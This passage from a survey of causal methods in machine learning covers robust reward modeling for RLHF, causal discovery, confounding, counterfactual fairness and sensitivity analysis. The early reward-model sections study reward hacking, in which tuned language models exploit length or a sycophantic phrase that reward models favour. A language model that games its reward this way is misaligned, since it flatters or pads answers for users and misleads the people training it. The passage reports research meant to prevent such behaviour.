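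On reWordBench, which paraphrases RewardBench's test items or adds irrelevant text to them, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM, so most of its advantage on the altered text was already present on the original text.

A successor, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds a measure of relevance instead of new comparisons. It trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. Each training prompt has four answers by different writers, so that differences in style average out. A small reconstruction error suggests that an answer addresses its prompt, and the reward model's training loss includes this error. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2 to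 86.8 percent.

The decoder favored the answers people chose over stylistic rewrites of them 87.7 percent of the time, but it could not distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, because it measures relevance and a bad answer can also be relevant. Refusing a harmful request even looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off the decoder's signal when it conflicts too strongly with the recorded choice.

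### Making the reward independent of a feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* uses the independence penalties described earlier. For length, it sorts answers into bins and penalizes differences between the bins' reward distributions. An unconditional version compares all answers, while a conditional version compares chosen and rejected answers only within their own group.

Its sycophancy experiment puts the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen answer in 80 percent of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20 percent. The researchers then tuned a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase was:

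| Reward model | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7 |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6 |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8 |

As in Veitch and colleagues' suffix experiment, the conditional penalty probably did better because the phrase is unrelated to the content among answers with the same label (here, chosen or rejected).

The measure makes the improvement hard to interpret. A language model that used the phrase in 97 percent of its answers to every prompt would also score about 20 percent, because all 50 samples must contain it. The user's suggestion was correct in every prompt, so the test measures a habit of wording rather than agreement with false beliefs.

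Neither penalty was consistently better. In a film review test, the unconditional penalty raised accuracy from about 74 to 88 percent on reviews that mentioned the concept linked to the label, while the conditional penalty lowered it to about 58 percent. On questions such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should get priority for a kidney transplant, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.058 with the unconditional penalty and to 0.084 with the conditional one. But the conditional penalty increased the implicit gender effect from 0.181 to 0.264.

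*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's representation into two parts. One part predicts preferences, and adversarial training removes information about the reward from the other. The split avoids a choice between the two penalties, but the model still learns from people's choices, which response length can influence.

### From reward scores to the language model's behavior

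RewardBench evaluates reward models, which are trained in the second step of RLHF, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better answers from the final language model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* warns that accurate reward models do not always lead to better behavior, because tuning can exploit features that correlate with quality without causing it.

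Some of the evidence on behavior comes from best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of N answers from an unchanged language model. With N = 32, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better than RRM's in 45 percent of cases, RRM's better in 22 percent, and the rest as ties. This shows that Crome selects well, but not how a language model would change if trained against it. Lu and colleagues also report higher win rates and shorter answers in best-of-N selection.

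The experiments in *Beyond Reward Hacking* tune the language model. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also tuned theirs, using reward models to label its answers and then training it on the resulting pairs. They included ODIN, an earlier method that splits the score into quality and length and uses only the quality part. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to GPT-4's, with and without a correction for length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations.

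| Reward model | Win rate (%) | Win rate corrected for length (%) | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1 | 33.5 | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1 | 48.3 | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 43.3 | 52.5 | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 43.2 | 51.7 | 8.44 | 1,722 |

RRM made answers about 30 percent shorter and improved every score compared with the ordinary reward model. The ties between off-topic answers contributed little, so most of the gain came from comparing on-topic answers with off-topic ones. On MT-Bench, ODIN did slightly better than RRM, even though ODIN corrects only for length.

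Whether ODIN beats the ordinary reward model depends on how the evaluation treats length. ODIN loses by four points on the plain win rate but wins by 15 after a correction for length. The correction estimates how much length sways the judge and removes that part. If longer answers are sometimes better, the correction has to separate the judge's bias from real quality, which is the same difficulty the reward models face.

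## Which causal assumptions data can check

A reward model that ignores length is an improvement only if length does not itself make answers better. Every causal method depends on such assumptions about what affects what. Binkyte and colleagues concede that observational data alone cannot, in general, separate spurious dependencies from stable mechanisms. Experiments can settle more of these questions, but some claims about counterfactuals could not be settled even by running every possible experiment.

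### The direction of an arrow

Suppose a survey of 1,000 people (the numbers are invented) records whether they exercise, X, and whether they sleep well, Y:

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 320 | 80 |
| Do not exercise | 180 | 420 |

If exercise affects sleep (X → Y), the table arises when 40 percent of people exercise, and 80 percent of those who exercise sleep well, compared with 30 percent of the rest. If sleep affects exercise (Y → X), the same table arises when half of all people sleep well, and 64 percent of good sleepers exercise, compared with 16 percent of bad sleepers. Both accounts fit every cell exactly, so a larger survey would not show which is right. But they imply different results if everyone started to exercise. The share who sleep well would rise from 50 to 80 percent under X → Y and stay at 50 percent under Y → X.

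Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and data cannot distinguish them. X → Y and Y → X are equivalent because neither implies any independence. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are equivalent because each implies only that X and Z are independent given Y. Data can distinguish these three from the collider X → Y ← Z, where X and Z are independent but generally become dependent given Y. In general, if no variables are hidden, two graphs are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

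Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that data can identify a graph up to this equivalence under the causal Markov assumption and faithfulness, but that faithfulness is itself untestable. A small example shows why:

- M = X + noise₁
- Y = X − M + noise₂

If X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through M, X and Y are independent even though X affects Y. M is dependent on both X and Y, and conditioning on M makes X and Y dependent. The collider X → M ← Y implies exactly the same pattern. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore reverse the arrow from M to Y, and no further independence test would reveal the mistake.

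Exact cancellation is improbable. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a proof that, for any given graph, it occurs for only a negligible share of parameter values. Near-cancellation is the practical problem, because a weak dependence may be indistinguishable from none in a limited dataset. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that a stronger version of faithfulness fails for a large share of parameter values. It also says that a single wrong decision about independence can lead to further errors in the PC algorithm, which Nastl and Hardt tried.

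If we assume a form for the equations, we can use data to tell which variable is the cause. Suppose X causes Y through the equation Y = X + N, where X and N are independent coin flips worth −1 or +1. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which has the same distribution whatever X is. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but −1 or +1 when Y is 0. The error is therefore independent of the input only when we predict the effect from the cause. If X and N are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the error is independent of the input in both directions, so this test can't identify the cause.

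Reisach and colleagues list several conditions under which the whole causal graph is identifiable if there are no hidden confounders. The equations can be linear with non-Gaussian noise, strictly nonlinear with additive noise, or linear with Gaussian noise that has the same variance for every variable. Data can count against such an assumption, for example when the errors depend on the input whichever variable is treated as the cause. But a good fit in one direction does not prove that the assumption holds.

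An experiment can distinguish X → Y from Y → X without any assumption about noise. If researchers assign exercise at random, X → Y predicts that 80 percent of the exercise group and 30 percent of the other group will sleep well, while Y → X predicts 50 percent in both groups.

### Hidden common causes

The survey table also fits a graph with no arrow between exercise and sleep. Suppose half of all people work regular hours, and of these, 70 percent exercise and 90 percent sleep well. Among everyone else, 10 percent exercise and 10 percent sleep well. If exercise and sleep are independent within each group, these numbers reproduce all four cells of the table. When working hours aren't recorded, all three explanations fit the data equally well.

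Confounding can also hide an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example that amounts to four equally common types of patient:

| Receives treatment | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent, because the only patients who need the treatment are currently untreated. Yet the treatment looks useless, since half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients now recover.

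Hidden causes are a particular problem for methods that look for relationships shared by all environments. Reddy and colleagues point out that when a hidden confounder U becomes more or less common, the distribution of features and label given U can stay the same. Nobody can find this stable relationship in data that do not include U.

### Counterfactuals that experiments cannot settle

Suppose group membership A and an unobserved variable U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two possible equations for a feature X are X = U and X = A xor U, where A xor U is 1 if A and U differ and 0 if they match.

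| A | U | X if X = U | X if X = A xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under either equation, each combination of values of A and X occurs in a quarter of the population. If an experimenter sets one of the variables to 0 or 1 for everyone, the other still takes each of its two values with probability 1/2. Observations and experiments on A and X therefore give the same results under both equations.

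Changing a person's A while holding U fixed leaves X the same for everyone if X = U, but changes it for everyone if X = A xor U. A predictor that outputs X satisfies demographic parity in both cases, but it is counterfactually fair only if X = U. This problem would arise even if an experimenter could change race or sex alone, so it is separate from the dispute over whether such a change makes sense.

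Ibeling and Icard give nearly the same example. If A is a treatment and X is survival, the xor equation describes a treatment that saves half of all patients and kills the other half, while X = U describes one that does nothing. In both cases, a perfect randomized trial would find 50 percent survival with and without the treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost every structural causal model, no level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one. A level collapses to a lower one if all models that agree with the true model at the lower level also agree with it at the higher one. "Almost every" means that, under any smooth distribution over models, the probability of drawing a model with a collapse is zero.

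Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every causal model, there is another that fits the same observations but gives different experimental results. In special cases, experimental results can determine every counterfactual. If X is a coin flip and Y always copies X, experiments that set X would show Y copying it every time, which leaves only one possible answer about what Y would have been had X been different. To show that experiments don't determine every counterfactual in typical models, the proof takes two noise values under which a variable would respond differently to an intervention. Swapping the two responses with a small probability changes some counterfactuals but no experimental result.

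Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem, because assumptions can supply what the data lack. But Ibeling and Icard prove that any assumption that would generally let us calculate counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, even if we know the order in which the variables arise. The lending example relied on such an assumption when it subtracted the same 5.5 points from every disadvantaged applicant's score. An ideal experiment could show how the distribution of scores would change, but not that each person's score would change by that amount.

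### Discovery algorithms on simulated data

Researchers need data with a known causal graph to evaluate a causal discovery algorithm, and *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) calls the scarcity of such real-world data a fundamental challenge. Most evaluations therefore use simulations, but Reisach and colleagues found that data from common simulations contain unintended clues to the true graph.

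In these simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. If B = wA + noise, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise. Researchers often draw weights with a size between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these weights have a size above 1, which makes B vary more than A, so variance tends to grow along the arrows.

Reisach and colleagues measure this with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is about what chance would give. The average was above 0.94 in their linear simulations. They then tested a deliberately simple method:

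1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Regress each variable on all the earlier ones, using a technique that drops weak predictors.
3. Draw an arrow from each predictor that remains.

This performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. Recording a length in centimeters instead of meters multiplies its variance by 10,000, which could reverse an arrow inferred by an algorithm that depends on variance.

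Some clues to the causal order survive rescaling. In a chain that starts with a variance of 1, where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the correlations between neighbors are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise in the direction of the arrows and stay the same after rescaling, so a method could exploit this pattern too. On real measurements of proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and the algorithms did not rank as they had in the simulations.

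### Discovery algorithms on real data

Some newer tests of causal discovery use physical systems. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes Causal Chambers, laboratory devices with a known causal structure and variables that a computer can set. *FoundCause* (2026), a discovery model that allows for hidden confounders, was tested on 14 datasets, including one from these devices. Jonnalagedda and colleagues object that most real benchmarks with known graphs share convenient properties: continuous variables, frequent measurements and stable mechanisms. Medical and business records often lack all three.

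They therefore built a benchmark from 31 quarters of records on 2,901 American companies. It covers 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue. Three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items from accounting knowledge, not from the data. After the researchers excluded uncertain cases, 222 action-item pairs were labeled direct and 429 not direct.

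The score is the probability that a method ranks a pair in which the action directly affects the item above a pair in which it does not, so 0.5 is chance. When ranking the items for each action, discovery algorithms scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while a simple lagged correlation scored 0.824. But a rule that only counted how often other actions directly affect an item scored 0.860, so a method can do well on this task largely by knowing which items many actions affect. Ranking the actions for each item removes that advantage. Lagged correlation then scored 0.643, and the best discovery algorithm scored 0.579.

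Rare actions explain part of the failure. The basic test needed about 752 occurrences of an action to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. The effects of different actions are also hard to separate because companies often took several in the same quarter. The median action shared its quarter with another action by the same company 89 percent of the time.

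More surprisingly, for items such as income and cash flow, adjusting for the other direct causes in the annotators' graph lowered the basic test's score from 0.647 to 0.533. The graph may lack important variables, or some labels may be wrong.

The results are discouraging, but they do not show that discovery is impossible on such data. Two of the algorithms were so slow that the researchers ran them only in restricted form. However, the researchers chose each method's settings using the correct labels, which a real user would not have, so the scores are probably higher than a real user would get.

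### Testing a graph's implications

Someone who already has a graph can test the independences it implies:

1. For each pair of variables with no arrow between them, use the graph to find other variables that should make the pair independent.
2. Test whether the pair is independent once those variables are fixed.
3. If a dependence remains, look for a missing arrow or a hidden common cause.

A failed independence test is more informative about a causal graph than a passed one, because all Markov equivalent graphs pass the same tests and a test on a small dataset can miss a real dependence. The graph X → Y implies no independence, so no independence test can reject it.

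Another test is to compare environments, as invariant causal prediction does. Suppose the confounded version of the exercise survey is true, and researchers repeat it in a city where 80 percent of people work regular hours. They would find that 87 percent of those who exercise sleep well, compared with 56 percent of the rest, up from 80 and 30 percent in the first survey. This counts against a stable, unconfounded effect of exercise on sleep. But the percentages could also change if sleep affects exercise instead, or if the effect of exercise is different in the new city. The same ambiguity underlies the dispute over shifting "causal" features in tabular data.

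A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect but a suspected confounder can. In the survey, one could ask how well people slept before they took up exercise. If those who later exercised already slept better, exercise cannot fully explain the difference.

Researchers can also use a placebo cause, such as an invented date for an event. Jonnalagedda and colleagues cite Bertrand and colleagues (2004), who found that tests on slowly changing data find effects of placebo events far too often unless the tests account for the slow change. In Jonnalagedda and colleagues' benchmark, methods still scored above 0.5 on data with shifted timing, so they compared each method with its own placebo score instead of with chance. A negative control that shows no effect is reassuring only if the confounder would have affected it.

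### Bounds on what the data leave open

Data may narrow the range of possible values for an effect even when they cannot determine it exactly. In the survey, 32 percent of all people exercise and sleep well. If everyone exercised, these people would still sleep well, but the data do not show how the 60 percent who do not exercise now would sleep, so the total share who sleep well could be anywhere from 32 to 92 percent. By the same reasoning, it would be between 18 and 58 percent if nobody exercised. The effect of exercise could be anywhere from −26 to +74 percentage points, so the data do not show whether exercise improves or worsens sleep.

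A randomized trial would narrow this a great deal. Suppose it found that 80 percent sleep well with exercise and 30 percent without, an effect of 50 points. The share of people who sleep well only if they exercise could still be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. It cannot exceed 70 percent, because 30 percent sleep well without exercise.

Bounds do not help in the two-coin example, where A might affect everybody's X or nobody's. To narrow the bounds, we need stronger assumptions, for example that exercise never makes anyone sleep worse. In the trial, this assumption would mean that exactly 50 percent of people sleep well only if they exercise.

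### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Sensitivity analysis assumes an amount of confounding rather than estimating it. A researcher recalculates the result for a range of strengths of confounding, finds the strength at which the conclusion would change, and asks experts whether that much confounding is plausible. For instance, Jonnalagedda and colleagues report that a confounder would have to be 11 times as strong as company size to explain the associations their graph leaves unexplained.

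Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this idea to the law school data from Kusner and colleagues' study. In their graph, race affects both a student's earlier grades and the entrance exam score, and earlier grades also affect the exam score. They allowed a hidden factor to affect both grades and exam score, which makes the noise terms of the two equations correlated. The steps are:

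1. Fit the equations with no hidden factor, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on the unexplained parts of the grades and exam score, as Kusner and colleagues did.
2. Choose a correlation p between the noise terms and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate what each student's grades and exam score would have been with a different race.
4. Apply the original predictor to these values, and average the squared change in its predictions. This average is the counterfactual unfairness.
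5. Repeat for other values of p.

With more than two features, the procedure searches for the most damaging set of correlations up to a chosen limit. Kilbertus and colleagues applied this version to a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting employees' health from satisfaction with their job, manager and organization. Race was the protected attribute.

In both datasets, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, leveled off, and rose again near the upper end. It stayed lower than the unfairness of an ordinary predictor that used all the features and of one that left out only race. In the law school data, negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the second.

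These results are encouraging, but the quantities compared are not equivalent. The "unfairness" of the ordinary predictors is the average squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's, not the change in their own predictions when race changes.

The law school test may also be an easy one. If the equations were exactly linear and race shared no hidden cause with the features, this kind of confounding would not harm counterfactual fairness, which depends only on race's total effect. The confounding would change how much of race's effect on the exam score seems to run through earlier grades, but not the total. Path-specific fairness would be more vulnerable because it requires separating those paths. The analysis also assumes that every arrow in the causal graph points the right way, so it cannot show what happens if one is wrong.

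### Graphs from experts and language models

Data rarely determine a graph, so someone usually has to propose one. The company benchmark provides a rare measure of how well experts agree. Its three annotators agreed much more often about which arrows to leave out than about which to include. They were unanimous on 347 of the 429 pairs that counted as not direct (81 percent), but on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs (43 percent).

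These annotators had written instructions and worked in a field where accounting rules fix many of the mechanisms, so agreement may well be lower on questions such as what affects a person's income. Even unanimous agreement would not prove that an arrow is correct, because experts can share the same mistaken belief. If two experts draw different graphs, a researcher can run the analysis with both and see whether the conclusion changes.

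Language models can propose graphs from variable names alone. *CauScientist* (2026) includes this approach as a baseline, prompting two versions of the language model Qwen3 for the graphs of four standard networks on topics such as lung disease and patient monitoring. These graphs were published between 1988 and 2010, so a language model may have seen them in training. A high score would therefore be poor evidence that it could draw a correct graph for a new hospital's records.

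Such tests also treat the published graph as the truth. *CauScientist* generated its data, including the results of interventions, from the networks. An algorithm that recovers the graph has recovered what the graph's designers believed, which may not match how real patients behave.

A language model can suggest variables that a researcher forgot, but the causal arrows it suggests are hypotheses that need the same tests and sensitivity analysis as any others. The census analysis that classified household role as a confounder of gender shows what can go wrong when nobody questions a variable's place in the graph.

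### When the variables are unknown too

Anyone building a causal model of images has to identify the variables as well as the arrows between them, because no fixed set of pixels corresponds to "the feet" or "the background".

Suppose two independent factors produce each picture: a, which sets the animal's shape, and b, which sets the shade of the background. Both follow a standard bell curve. Now define

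c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

Like a and b, c and d are independent and follow the same bell curve. Since a and b can be recalculated from c and d, a model that uses c and d can generate exactly the same pictures, and no number of pictures would show which pair is right. But changing d while holding c fixed alters both the animal and the background, so a method that removed d as a nuisance factor would also discard information about the animal.

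Additional information can resolve this. If two pictures differ only in the background, b changes and a does not, while c and d both change. Enough pairs of this kind can separate the animal from the background, but they don't determine the scale on which a model measures either one. The pictures in a pair must not differ in any other way, which is difficult to ensure. In the chest X-rays described earlier, edits meant to change only the viewing direction also seemed to alter signs of disease.

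Text poses the same problem. A program can count the words in an answer, but there is no such measure for thoroughness or politeness, and people may disagree about what these include. Binkyte and colleagues note that causal pathways in large models are only implicit in the models' internal representations and text generation.

Poor measurement also undermines tests of a causal graph. In the chain from species to the shape of the feet to the outline in a photograph, species and outline should be independent given the shape of the feet. If a model measures that shape with some error, conditioning on the measurement does not fully control for the shape itself, so species and outline remain dependent. A researcher could not tell from the test alone whether this dependence came from a wrong graph or from measurement error.
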